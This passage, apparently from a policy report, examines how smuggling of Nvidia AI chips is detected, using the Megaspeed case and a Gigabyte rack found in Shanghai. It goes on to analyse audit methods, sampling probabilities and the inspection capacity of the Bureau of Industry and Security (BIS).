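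Companies also have a financial interest in who runs the checks. Those such as Lucid Computing, which is developing location certificates, could gain customers from a legal requirement. Nvidia would benefit if the department accepted Fleet Intelligence, but it would then be responsible for finding evidence that could cost it sales. BIS could reduce this conflict of interest by having an independent organisation run the landmark servers and receive the GPUs' signed replies directly.

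## Megaspeed and the Nvidia rack found in Shanghai

Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, illustrate the risk of relying on a seller that has a commercial interest in not finding smuggled chips. Huang at one point said that Nvidia had counted every GPU. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections and that Nvidia had then stopped selling to it.

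Six days before the hearing, Bloomberg reported that a rack with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs was in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed's founder. The rack's manufacturer traced it to a customer in Malaysia. How it got from there to China is still unclear, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

### A very large customer

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023, and Nvidia approved the company within four days, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Megaspeed began as a spinoff of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business, and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

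Bloomberg reviewed trade records and put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia equipment at about $4.6 billion, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Megaspeed rented much of this equipment to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. At $400,000 per eight-GPU server, $4.6 billion would buy about 11,500 servers with 92,000 GPUs. The real number could be quite different, but there were clearly too many GPUs for an inspector to count in an afternoon.

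### The boxes that stayed closed

Huang told the senators that data centres often keep new servers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up. According to The Korea Times, he said Nvidia had looked into its shipments to Megaspeed but eventually "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

This account leaves out most of what an investigator would need, including the number of boxes, the site and the date. The US government dates Nvidia's no-sale decision to June 2025, so if Huang has the order of events right, Megaspeed was restricting the inspections by then. Megaspeed had subsidiaries outside Singapore, so the boxes could have been in any of several countries.

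Even the word "impression" is ambiguous. Megaspeed's staff may have refused outright to open the boxes, or they may have kept postponing the visit. An honest company could do either, for example to meet a customer's demand for confidentiality or to avoid damaging new equipment. Nvidia could clear up much of this by publishing its inspection records, including how many boxes its staff saw and opened at each site and what reasons Megaspeed gave for refusing.

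The closed boxes are hard to reconcile with Huang's earlier statement that Nvidia had counted every GPU. Both could be true if Nvidia finished its count before Megaspeed began to refuse, or if Huang meant every GPU that Megaspeed had shown to Nvidia. The inspectors might also have counted closed boxes and multiplied by eight, but that count would have included any boxes that were empty or held dummies like those in the New York case.

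Huang also testified that Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. According to CBS News, he did not believe that it had. The lack of proof is weak evidence in Megaspeed's favour, because Nvidia could not check some of the places where proof might have been. Huang's belief deserves little weight, because he had a personal relationship with Alice Huang that began in late 2024 and lasted at least about a year.

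Teter's decision is better evidence that something had gone wrong. CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says* reports that Teter told lawmakers he had not known about the relationship. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China Committee, said it was still unclear to him why Huang maintained that Megaspeed had done nothing wrong when Teter had put it on the list and Nvidia had never removed it. Teter may have acted as a precaution. A supplier can reasonably stop selling to a customer that won't open its boxes, even without proof of what is in them.

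It is also unclear who at Nvidia had the authority to insist on a full inspection. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang told lawmakers that Teter was in charge of export compliance, and Teter told them the next day that he wasn't (Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026)). Engadget's *US lawmakers say NVIDIA lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang's testimony* reports that Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer. Meeks also said that Teter knew of no verification by Nvidia of its H200s after they were shipped to China. Those shipments are separate from the Megaspeed case, but Teter's reported answer suggests that Nvidia did not routinely check its products after delivery.

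### The visit by US officials

The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), published in November, gives the US government's own timeline. According to a law firm's summary, The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers conducted an end-use check at the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

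According to The Legal 500, the statement does not identify the items under investigation. An outsider can't tell whether the agents examined thousands of servers, a few, or only an office. If the whole check took place in Singapore, the agents could not have examined anything Megaspeed kept in Malaysia or Indonesia.

Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* places the visit after Nvidia decided not to sell to Megaspeed. If Nvidia had told the agents about the closed boxes, they could have asked specifically to see them. But Nvidia and the investigators do not seem to have worked closely together. In August 2025, Teter contacted Commerce investigators after they had declined a meeting, according to RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026). RedState is a partisan site and relies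 here on other outlets' reporting. It adds, citing the New York Times, that the Justice Department later asked the agents to pause their work, while Commerce maintains that the agents followed procedure.

Huang told the Senate that he did not recall any federal official questioning him about smuggling. He also said that, to his knowledge, no law enforcement agency had asked him to preserve or hand over records. His answers fit the government's timeline if the May 2025 request went to Nvidia's lawyers, but it would be surprising if nobody had told the chief executive about an investigation of such a large customer.

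### Sales after the no-sale decision

Nvidia's decision did not necessarily stop Megaspeed, which could still try to buy complete machines from server builders or distributors, from getting more GPUs. Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said Megaspeed kept buying chips after Nvidia put it on the list. He asked whether the list also covered Megaspeed's subsidiaries Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, RedState reports.

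Trade records give some support to his claim. According to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026), shipping data that Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026. One of the subsidiary's suppliers was Giga Computing, a unit of the Taiwanese server builder Gigabyte. Some of the later imports may have been old orders or spare parts, so they don't prove that anyone ignored Nvidia's decision. But because of them, an inspector could not have assumed that no new GPUs arrived after June 2025.

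### Megaspeed's denial and its census

Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable US and local laws. On 12 November 2026, it said it had cooperated with US inspections and had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

Megaspeed's claim doesn't directly contradict Huang's testimony, because he was describing Nvidia's inspections and Megaspeed was describing the government's. A company that turned away a supplier might well let in officers who arrive with the police.

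If the law firm starts its census with Megaspeed's own inventory, it may confirm that every listed GPU exists and still miss unlisted ones. The firm would do better to start with the sales records of Nvidia, Gigabyte and the other suppliers, then ask Megaspeed to account for each machine. The Commerce Department may already have some of those records, since it asked Nvidia for records of indirect sales too.

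The census also comes 17 months after Nvidia's no-sale decision. Megaspeed could have installed, sold or replaced the contents of any closed box since then. An accurate count in late 2026 would show what Megaspeed has at that time, but working out what was in the boxes in 2025 would require installation logs, power bills and shipping records.

### The three governments' inquiries

The US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and had not announced charges against Megaspeed by early December 2026. On 23 November, the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed, several affiliates and a Singapore unit of Alibaba to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that BIS will review licence applications for all seven companies with a presumption of denial.

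The US listed the companies because of a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to Eastland and Diaz in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*. The rule contains no claim that a diversion took place. Senator Cotton's office (2025) had gone further in an October letter to the Commerce Secretary, calling Megaspeed "yet another case of diversion". Alibaba denies that its unit diverted restricted chips.

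McGuire argued that the listing would have little effect because it left out a provision that extends US controls to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips. The presumption of denial therefore still has a practical effect for those chips.

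Singaporean authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they asked the United States for help tracing server shipments. RedState reports that two people familiar with the case described Washington's cooperation as limited. Singapore has also charged a Chinese national over the purchase of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The charge is against an individual and doesn't establish anything about Megaspeed's servers.

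Malaysia is investigating whether someone re-exported AI hardware that a Megaspeed subsidiary had imported. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks, which suggests that the government lacks a complete list of buyers. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* also reports that the government admits it has no specific law to stop physical re-exports of chips. This is puzzling because customs had seized servers in Kuala Lumpur the previous month for lacking a permit. The permit rule may have gaps, or the government may have meant a different legal power.

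### A serial number in a loan document

The Shanghai rack came to light because a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had used it as collateral for a 96 million yuan loan from Shanghai Innovation Bank. The bank's filings to Chinese regulators in November 2026 included the rack's serial number. Lenders want this number so they can show which machine they may seize if the borrower doesn't pay. The holder of the restricted hardware therefore had a good reason to identify it correctly.

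Bloomberg's reporters entered the number into a public warranty database. It listed Gigabyte as the manufacturer and a model name matching Gigabyte's version of the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 36 CPUs. Gigabyte declined to tell the reporters when it had sold the rack or to whom.

Bloomberg published its report on 27 November. Three days later, Gigabyte's spokesperson Vincent Liu told a press conference that Gigabyte had matched the serial number to a system it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post reports that this was a sample unit and that smaller deliveries to the same customer followed. Liu said Gigabyte had obtained the required export permits and the customer had signed an agreement not to divert the equipment. Gigabyte did not name the customer, but said it had asked for an explanation and would stop supplying the customer if it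 confirmed a breach.

The evidence that the rack is in Shanghai is good, but it consists of documents, and the Bloomberg report doesn't describe anyone seeing the machine. Gigabyte's match makes it very unlikely that the number was made up, but a borrower could in principle copy a real number from a photograph and pledge a rack that it doesn't have. A bank that lends 96 million yuan presumably checks its collateral, and an inspector who could enter the building would quickly find out whether the rack is there.

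The rack's number also doesn't confirm that all 72 GPUs are there. That figure comes from the model's specification, which lists 18 compute trays with four GPUs each. Someone could remove a tray and leave the label on the frame.

### What the serial records left unexplained

Reporters used the serial number to get from a loan document to the manufacturer, which then used it to identify the rack's first customer. Investigators now know which company to question and which later deliveries to check. The lookup in the warranty database probably took minutes. Without the number, investigators would have had to search through every GB300 rack Gigabyte had sold.

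A company called Shanghai Kezhan disclosed that it had 32 servers with H200 GPUs at the same site. Their model names had a Gigabyte prefix, but the documents didn't include serial numbers, so Bloomberg could not trace them in the same way. These servers are also weaker evidence of a violation, because the United States has allowed some sales of H200s to China since January 2026. Blackwell GPUs have always needed a licence for China, and President Trump has said he doesn't want them to go there.

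But Gigabyte's sales record did not show the move. The company delivered the rack in late 2025, and the loan filing revealed its location about a year later. The customer had signed a promise, but Gigabyte had no routine check that revealed the rack was missing. Liu said that neither US officials nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted the company. If Shanghai Shuoyao had paid in cash, the rack might still be undiscovered. Fleet Intelligence could have revealed sooner that the rack was missing if the customer had been required to enrol it, but Nvidia released that software months after the delivery.

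The record also doesn't explain how the rack reached China. The Malaysian customer may have sent it there or sold it to a company that did, and investigators can't tell which from the serial number. Such racks are about two metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kg. A smuggler can take one apart and ship the trays separately, although Huang once claimed that the racks were too big to smuggle. Moving a complete rack requires a freight company, which keeps records that investigators can look for.

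Trade records for an earlier shipment to the same data centre's operators are inconsistent. In May 2025, Shanghai Kezhan received goods worth $11 million by air from Malaysia, according to trade data that Bloomberg reviewed. The customs document described them as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers. Each unit cost $264,108, which is far too much for a storage chassis but about right for a server with Hopper GPUs. The total suggests about 42 units. The shipment can't have included the GB300 rack, because Gigabyte delivered that to Malaysia months later.

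Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sale list in June 2025, before Gigabyte had delivered the rack, so the rack was not in any of the boxes that led to that decision. It could have passed through a Megaspeed company afterwards. Gigabyte declined to comment on whether Megaspeed was a customer.

Megaspeed's connections to the data centre are close enough to deserve investigation. Shanghai Shuoyao describes itself as one of Megaspeed's service providers and calls the relationship "ordinary commercial cooperation". In 2024, Megaspeed showed investors an artist's image of the Shanghai project as its largest data centre, without naming the country. Alice Huang has ties to several of the project's investors, though Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the site.

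Loan filings also show only equipment that someone has pledged. TechSpot reports that Reuters found up to $270 million of AI computing equipment in Chinese central bank records of loans to companies linked to Alice Huang. That equipment could be most of the smuggled hardware at the site or a small part of it.

### Visible, declared and traced units

Nvidia's inspectors at Megaspeed could count only the units they saw. A census can add the units that the company declares, while the Shanghai trace began with one unit in the wrong country. Each method has a different blind spot:

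| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Count of visible units | How many machines the inspectors saw | Machines in closed boxes or at other sites |
| Count of declared units | Whether the holder's list agrees with sales records | False entries, if nobody examines the machines |
| Trace from a discovered unit | The manufacturer and first buyer of that unit | The route, and every unit that nobody has discovered |

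Suppose suppliers' records show that a cloud company bought 1,000 servers. Inspectors see 600 of them running and 400 closed boxes, and the company's list has all 1,000 serial numbers. But the company has sent 300 of the servers to China, and their boxes are empty. The visible count of 600 is correct, but the declared count of 1,000 is 300 too high, even though it matches the sales records.

Now a journalist finds one of the missing servers listed in a Chinese loan document. This accounts for only one server out of 300, but its serial number is also on the company's list, so either the list contains at least one false entry or somebody has copied a number. Either explanation would justify opening the 400 boxes.

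If the number is not on the list but the suppliers' records show that the company bought the server, the company has to explain where the server went. If the number leads to a different buyer, investigators learn nothing about the 400 boxes from the discovery. They would need the name of Gigabyte's Malaysian customer, and that customer's sales records, to know whether the Shanghai rack ever belonged to Megaspeed.

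## How an audit can test what is in the boxes

An auditor doesn't have to open all 400 boxes to discover that some are empty. In the example above, 300 were empty, so opening three at random would have exposed at least one empty box about 98 per cent of the time. But if the company had put replicas in the boxes, the auditor might have opened all 400 and noticed nothing. An audit therefore needs a fair way to choose the units and a test that a replica can't pass.

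Avellar and Grunewald describe five kinds of audit that don't depend on a chip's response time. BIS could carry out any of them, and so could private auditors if BIS set up an accreditation system.

| Method | What the auditor observes | Rated effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Licences, invoices and transport records | Low |
| On-site inspections | The machines and their serial numbers | High |
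| Remote video inspections | Live pictures from installed cameras | Medium |
| Auditor-directed walkthroughs | Live pictures from a camera that staff carry | Medium |
| Random return requests | The chip itself, at a US office | High |

Avellar and Grunewald state that the ratings are based on their own judgement, not tests. They considered three kinds of opponent: well-funded state-linked organisations, companies that buy through shell companies, and brokers who exist mainly to supply forbidden customers. "High" means that all three would find the method difficult to evade. A sophisticated opponent could get around a "medium" method, and an opponent with moderate resources could defeat a "low" method alone.

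### Following the paperwork

In a document check, the auditor picks a random sample of chips and traces each one on paper from the manufacturer to the data centre. The auditor first checks that the names, quantities and destinations agree across the export licence, the purchase order, the invoice and the buyer's statement of end use. The auditor then compares these documents with the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading (the transport document that lists the goods and the parties), and the warehouse's receiving reports. An exporter's compliance staff could also do this work, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could do much of the reading.

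Agreement between these documents is most informative when different companies wrote them. A carrier has little reason to invent a delivery, but a buyer who plans to divert the chips will readily sign a promise not to. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) applies the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to such audits and notes that end-use certificates are the buyer's statements about itself.

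The paper trail also tends to stop too early. Following a chip through several foreign resellers would require access to their records, so Avellar and Grunewald would limit the method to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries. In the New York case, the servers allegedly reached the declared buyer before a logistics company repacked them, so even perfect delivery papers would not have revealed the repacking.

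### Visiting the site

Before an on-site inspection, the company supplies its export licence, an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the logs of what arrived. It also names the people who will accompany the inspectors. According to Avellar and Grunewald, one defendant in the New York case allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. They recommend checking everyone's credentials on arrival.

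The inspectors count the chips, read the serial numbers on a random sample and compare both with the figures reported to BIS. They also look for signs that somebody has moved the labels, and test whether the equipment works. They then take photographs with the time and place recorded, and write a report listing any discrepancies.

The "high" rating depends heavily on how inspectors probe the machines. Avellar and Grunewald summarise the method as a visit in which inspectors visually check which chips are there, and the New York group allegedly built its dummies to pass that kind of check. The rating is reasonable if inspectors power up machines of their own choosing.

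A visit can be useful even without a good list of serial numbers. If a company has bought thousands of GPUs but its only building has room for a few hundred, inspectors can see a serious problem without checking any labels.

Asking a company for documents before a surprise visit warns it that inspectors may be coming. BIS could avoid this by requiring every large buyer to upload its inventory each quarter, whether or not BIS plans to visit.

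### Watching through a camera

For remote video inspections, the company installs cameras in the data centre and connects them to the auditor at an agreed time. Each camera holds a cryptographic certificate, so the auditor can confirm which device produced the pictures. Avellar and Grunewald would place every camera within view of another, so anyone who tampered with one would appear on the other. They worry that AI software could replace the live feed with a fake one, so they suggest asking staff to do something unexpected during the session.

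The certificate shows that the pictures came from a particular camera, but it can't show that the machines in them are real, because the camera could be photographing replicas. Cameras are therefore less useful for verifying contents than the attention to forged video might suggest.

Cameras are good at recording movement. International inspectors already use fixed cameras for this in nuclear plants, in housings that reveal tampering. Avellar and Grunewald also mention a system that combines cameras with laser scanners to detect movement around guarded items. If inspectors have powered up 200 servers and found them genuine, a camera on the only door can record whether anyone moves servers in or out, so the inspection's results can stay mostly reliable for months.

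In an auditor-directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows the auditor's directions, such as to turn left, show the third rack, open a particular server or hold up a code. This requires no installed cameras, and the company can't easily prepare for instructions that the auditor makes up during the call. But the employee controls where the camera points, and the auditor can't lift a heat sink or feel whether the air behind a rack is warm. The auditor might also be looking at the wrong building, so the pictures should carry a signed time and location.

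Neither method covers sites that the company hasn't declared. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA once relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began considering a much wider range of information about each country.

### Asking for a chip back

BIS can also check a chip without visiting the site, by making a random return request. It picks a serial number and tells the owner to send that chip to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a deadline of 24 to 48 hours and a well-known courier. They credit the idea to CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). Staff at the office check the chip's identifiers against the records, then send the chip back. A late or missing chip leads to an investigation.

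Data centres already replace faulty GPUs, so their staff know how to take one out, and BIS could lend the owner a spare in the meantime. Removal is harder in some new systems. A rack like the one traced to Shanghai holds its GPUs in trays of four, so BIS might have to request a whole tray.

The method works well against bulk diversion because the owner can't predict which chip BIS will choose, so keeping a few real GPUs to show to visitors would be of little use. If a company had sent half its GPUs to China and couldn't get them back within the deadline, five requests would catch it about 97 per cent of the time.

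A prompt return still doesn't prove that the chip was in the right country when the request arrived. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so a smuggler could bring one GPU back in hand luggage and give it to the courier there. Requesting several chips at once would make this much more expensive, particularly if they were in use in different servers.

The receiving office also has to test what arrives. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner might send a replica or put the requested number on another chip. They call for secure storage and staff trained to recognise such tricks. But staff can't verify a GPU module without a server to power it, so a test server in each office would make the method much stronger. Nobody has yet used random returns to enforce export controls, so the "high" rating is at best a reasonable prediction. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting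 in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, and a trial there would show how often honest owners miss the deadline.

### Scales, X-rays and a power cable

An auditor may want to test a carton during shipping without breaking its seal. Weighing and X-ray imaging are the obvious ways to do this, but Avellar and Grunewald include neither among their methods.

Suppose a packed server should weigh 150 kg, and each of its eight GPU modules weighs 2 kg with its heat sink. A server without any modules would be 16 kg too light, which an ordinary pallet scale would detect. One missing module would change the weight by only 1.3 per cent, and a different packing material or an extra cable set could hide that. Weighing is cheap enough that an exporter could reasonably do it at every handover. It would catch careless theft, but not a smuggler who added enough weight to make up for the missing modules.

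An X-ray image contains more detail. Auditors could compare it with an image of a genuine server of the same model to look for missing modules, although thick copper heat sinks would obscure part of the picture. Some replicas would be harder to detect than others, so an error rate measured on one replica design may not apply to another.

Even with better equipment, neither method can reliably distinguish a GPU that has failed electrically from one that works, because the two can have the same weight and visible structure. Smugglers could therefore build convincing dummies from broken GPUs, which large data centres discard every year. Opening the server and looking inside has the same limit.

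The table sets out what each test should be able to expose. It follows from how the tests work, not from trials.

| Test | Empty carton | Dummy of the right weight | Broken genuine GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the label | No | No | No |
| Weigh | Yes | No | No |
| X-ray | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Open and look | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Power on, attest and compute | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The power test is the only one in the table that distinguishes a working GPU from everything else. The cheaper tests can help an auditor decide which cartons to open first, but a carton that passes them should stay in the random sample.

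### How many units to test

Powering up every GPU in a large shipment takes a long time, so the auditor will usually test a sample. Let *f* be the fraction of listed units that are missing or fake, and let *q* be the probability that a check exposes a bad unit when the auditor reaches one. Each randomly chosen unit then has a probability of *q* × *f* of revealing the fraud. The auditor misses it with a probability of 1 − *qf* on one unit, and (1 − *qf*)ⁿ on *n* units in a row. The probability *P* of finding at least one bad unit is therefore about

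*P* = 1 − (1 − *qf*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the units are bad and the check never fails, the probability that a sample of 59 exposes at least one bad unit is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95 per cent. If the check exposes only half the bad units in the sample, the probability falls to about 78 per cent. If the check only reads labels and every replica has the right label, *q* and *P* are both zero, however many labels the auditor reads.

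This is how many units the auditor needs to check for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one bad unit:

| Fraction missing or fake | Perfect check (*q* = 1) | Check that misses half (*q* = 0.5) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5 | 11 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |

A sample of 59 units works about as well for a shipment of 100,000 as for one of 3,000. It works slightly better for a small shipment, because the auditor never picks the same unit twice. If 10 of 200 units are bad, the sample has about a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

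A data centre that can train a leading AI model needs so many chips that auditors can find evidence of diversion on that scale without checking every chip or every seller. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this argument for random audits in general. A smuggler who takes one GPU in a thousand would probably escape detection, but would need a long time to fill a data centre.

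If an auditor samples 59 of 24,000 GPUs and all 59 pass a perfect test, that is good evidence that fewer than about 5 per cent of the shipment is bad. Almost 1,200 units could still be bad, so the auditor can't conclude that all 24,000 GPUs are there.

The formula also assumes that each check is a separate chance to find the fraud. This often isn't true of GPUs in the same server, because smugglers tend to divert whole machines. If an auditor tests 59 GPUs from only eight servers, the sample is closer to eight independent checks than to 59. With 5 per cent of the servers replaced, the probability of detection drops from 95 to about 34 per cent. It is better to choose 59 different servers and test all the GPUs in each.

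Replicas cause a similar problem because they usually come from one workshop, so an inspector who can't recognise the first dummy probably won't recognise the tenth either. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that the sample includes a dummy and a 50 per cent chance that the inspector can recognise the design. The overall chance of detection is then about 48 per cent, rather than the 78 per cent it would be if the inspector had a separate chance of recognising each dummy. A larger sample barely improves it. Powering up even a few of the machines would be a better test than looking at hundreds.

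All of this depends on *q*, which auditors should measure rather than guess. An organiser could hide 20 dummies among genuine servers and ask inspectors to examine the whole group without telling them how many dummies there are. If they found 12, the best estimate of *q* would be 0.6, though with only 20 dummies the true value could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.8. The organiser should include dummies made from broken GPUs, since a test with only empty cases would overestimate *q*.

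One bad unit doesn't prove smuggling, because honest owners have broken GPUs too. The auditor should ask for an explanation and enlarge the sample. Two dead GPUs with repair tickets are a maintenance problem, but two empty cases with correct serial-number labels would justify stopping the audit and calling BIS.

### The list that the sample comes from

The fraction *f* is measured against all the units the company is supposed to have, not just those it displays. Suppose it bought 1,000 servers, sent 50 to China and lined up the other 950 for the auditor. If the auditor picks servers from the purchase records, each pick has a 5 per cent chance of being a missing one, but if the auditor picks from the racks, no sample size will reveal the fraud. Nvidia's inspectors would have had the same difficulty at Megaspeed with any boxes they couldn't open.

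The auditor should therefore start from the suppliers' sales records rather than from the company's own list. Several proposals go further and call for a permanent register of AI chips.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners and use it to choose the chips for return requests. BIS could also use the registry to compare different companies' reports. For example, if two data centres claimed the same GPU, BIS would see the conflict without a visit.

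*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide version. Manufacturers would register each powerful chip when they made it, and a tamper-resistant database would record every transfer, the chip's declared use and its location when in use. Certified third parties would audit the large sites. The paper acknowledges that AI chips are hard to track because they are easy to carry and factories make millions of them a year.

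Owners also need a reason to keep the register up to date. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the last recorded holder is responsible for a diverted chip. A reseller who failed to record a sale would remain liable for whatever the buyer did with the chip, so honest resellers would want to report promptly. A shell company that expects to disappear would have no such incentive, but the register would at least show who had sold to it.

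The register is weakest on foreign resales. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that covering re-exports would require cooperation that resellers and governments may not be willing to give. Even an incomplete register would be useful for identifying the first buyer abroad, where an investigation has to start.

The register should also list each chip's public key. If it listed only serial numbers, a borrowed GPU of the same model could pass the audit with the right serial number sticker on it.

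### Notice, identity and custody

A company that expects an inspection can move servers between sites to hide a shortfall. Suppose the register lists 500 servers at each of two sites, but the company has only 500 in total. If the auditor visits one site on Monday and the other on Wednesday, the company can move the same servers by lorry between visits, and both counts will match the register. Inspecting both sites on the same morning would expose the shortfall, as would checking device keys against the register.

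*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends inspections, often at short notice and at random times, in which inspectors choose a random sample of chips by their identifiers. It also recommends conducting interviews and collecting tips. Short notice makes inspections harder to arrange, since foreign governments may want to be told first and an engineer has to be available to open the servers. But several weeks of notice gives a dishonest host time to build replicas, and a few days may be enough to move labels onto replicas it already has.

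The auditor should name the selected units only after arriving. If the company gets the list a week earlier, it needs to have only those 59 servers ready, and the sample no longer represents the rest. Random return requests differ because their deadline limits what the owner can do after learning which unit was selected.

Who carries out the inspection matters as much as when. An auditor who agrees in advance to ignore any problems, like the allegedly "friendly" one in the New York case, reduces *q* to zero. Naming the auditor shortly before the visit leaves less time to arrange such an agreement. Two inspectors who don't usually work together are harder to bribe than one, although wages double.

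Custody means keeping control of a unit between one check and the next. If an auditor selects 59 closed cartons in the afternoon and tests them the next morning, the host has the night to replace the contents. The auditor can seal the selected cartons or leave a colleague with them, but it is better to test them before leaving the site.

A server can be moved after it passes the test, so one that passed in June may be in Shenzhen by August. Seals and cameras can keep the result valid for longer, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* suggests video surveillance in storage and transit as well as in data centres. Once the servers are running, remote location checks can replace some of this monitoring.

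### How many checks BIS can make

BIS has few people for this work. According to its reply in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia* (2026), it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten foreign locations during the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Two agents based in the United States travelled to cover other countries. BIS's records list 2,988 end-use checks in those two years across all kinds of controlled products.

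The number of checks has since risen. BIS completed 1,840 in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88 per cent of the total, and 1,786 of the checks took place after shipment. The figures don't show how many involved AI chips.

Sources differ on how many officers BIS has abroad. In June 2025, the head of BIS wanted to increase the number from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* describes a later plan to go from 25 to more than 65. BIS may have hired quickly in between, or the figure of 25 may include unfilled posts. The 2025 workload would be about 135 checks per officer with 12 officers, or about 65 with 25. Either way, few officers would have had several days to spend powering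 up servers.

Checks on exports to China and Hong Kong are especially sparse. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 174 post-shipment checks there in the 2024 fiscal year, against about 1.79 million exports, or roughly one in 10,000. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most US exports are outside its authority or pose little risk. The objection is fair, and BIS also picks its targets rather than checking at random, but with so few checks, a great deal depends on how well its staff choose them.

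In the Russia audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that specialists searched millions of shipping records by hand, using different methods and time periods. A senior BIS official compared the task to "finding a needle in a haystack". Without a consistent way to select shipments, BIS also can't use its results to estimate how common diversion is.

After a visit, the officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favourable" means that the buyer is using the goods as the licence allows, "unfavourable" means there are signs of a violation, and "unverified" means that the officer couldn't complete the check. Of 676 checks that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus, 38 were unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS argued that this combined rate of almost 20 per cent showed that the checks worked. They did find some problems, but nobody knows how many of the 544 favourable ratings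 were wrong. To find out, BIS would have to repeat some of those checks with a stronger test.

Missing records would make it difficult for an auditor to later compare two photographs of the same server. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined 157 of the checks and found that the case system lacked shipping records or other evidence for 111 of them, or 71 per cent. Specialists later produced more documents for 79. In seven cases they could find nothing, not even the officer's report.

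Of 642 approved post-shipment checks for China and Hong Kong between 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open, and BIS had not carried out 23 of those. Managers learned of this only from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. The goods in the 23 cases were worth $1.75 million, the price of four or five AI servers, so these cases do not account for large numbers of missing GPUs. They do show that BIS needs better management as well as more officers. BIS accepted both recommendations in the Inspector General's audit.

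BIS asked for $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, up from $235 million in 2026, and wants 40 more officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. CSIS argues that this kind of investment would do more than requiring new features in chips. That is partly right for verifying contents, because someone has to open the boxes. But officers who have only a list of serial numbers and no way to power on a server will be easy to fool, however many of them there are.

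### Auditors paid by the importer

Another way to get more inspections is to have private companies do them. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that importers of certain goods hire a BIS-accredited auditor. The auditor would inspect sites at random, examine a few servers closely and report signs of a violation to BIS. Accounting firms, testing companies such as SGS and TÜV, or new specialists could apply for accreditation. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalise an auditor that failed to carry it out.

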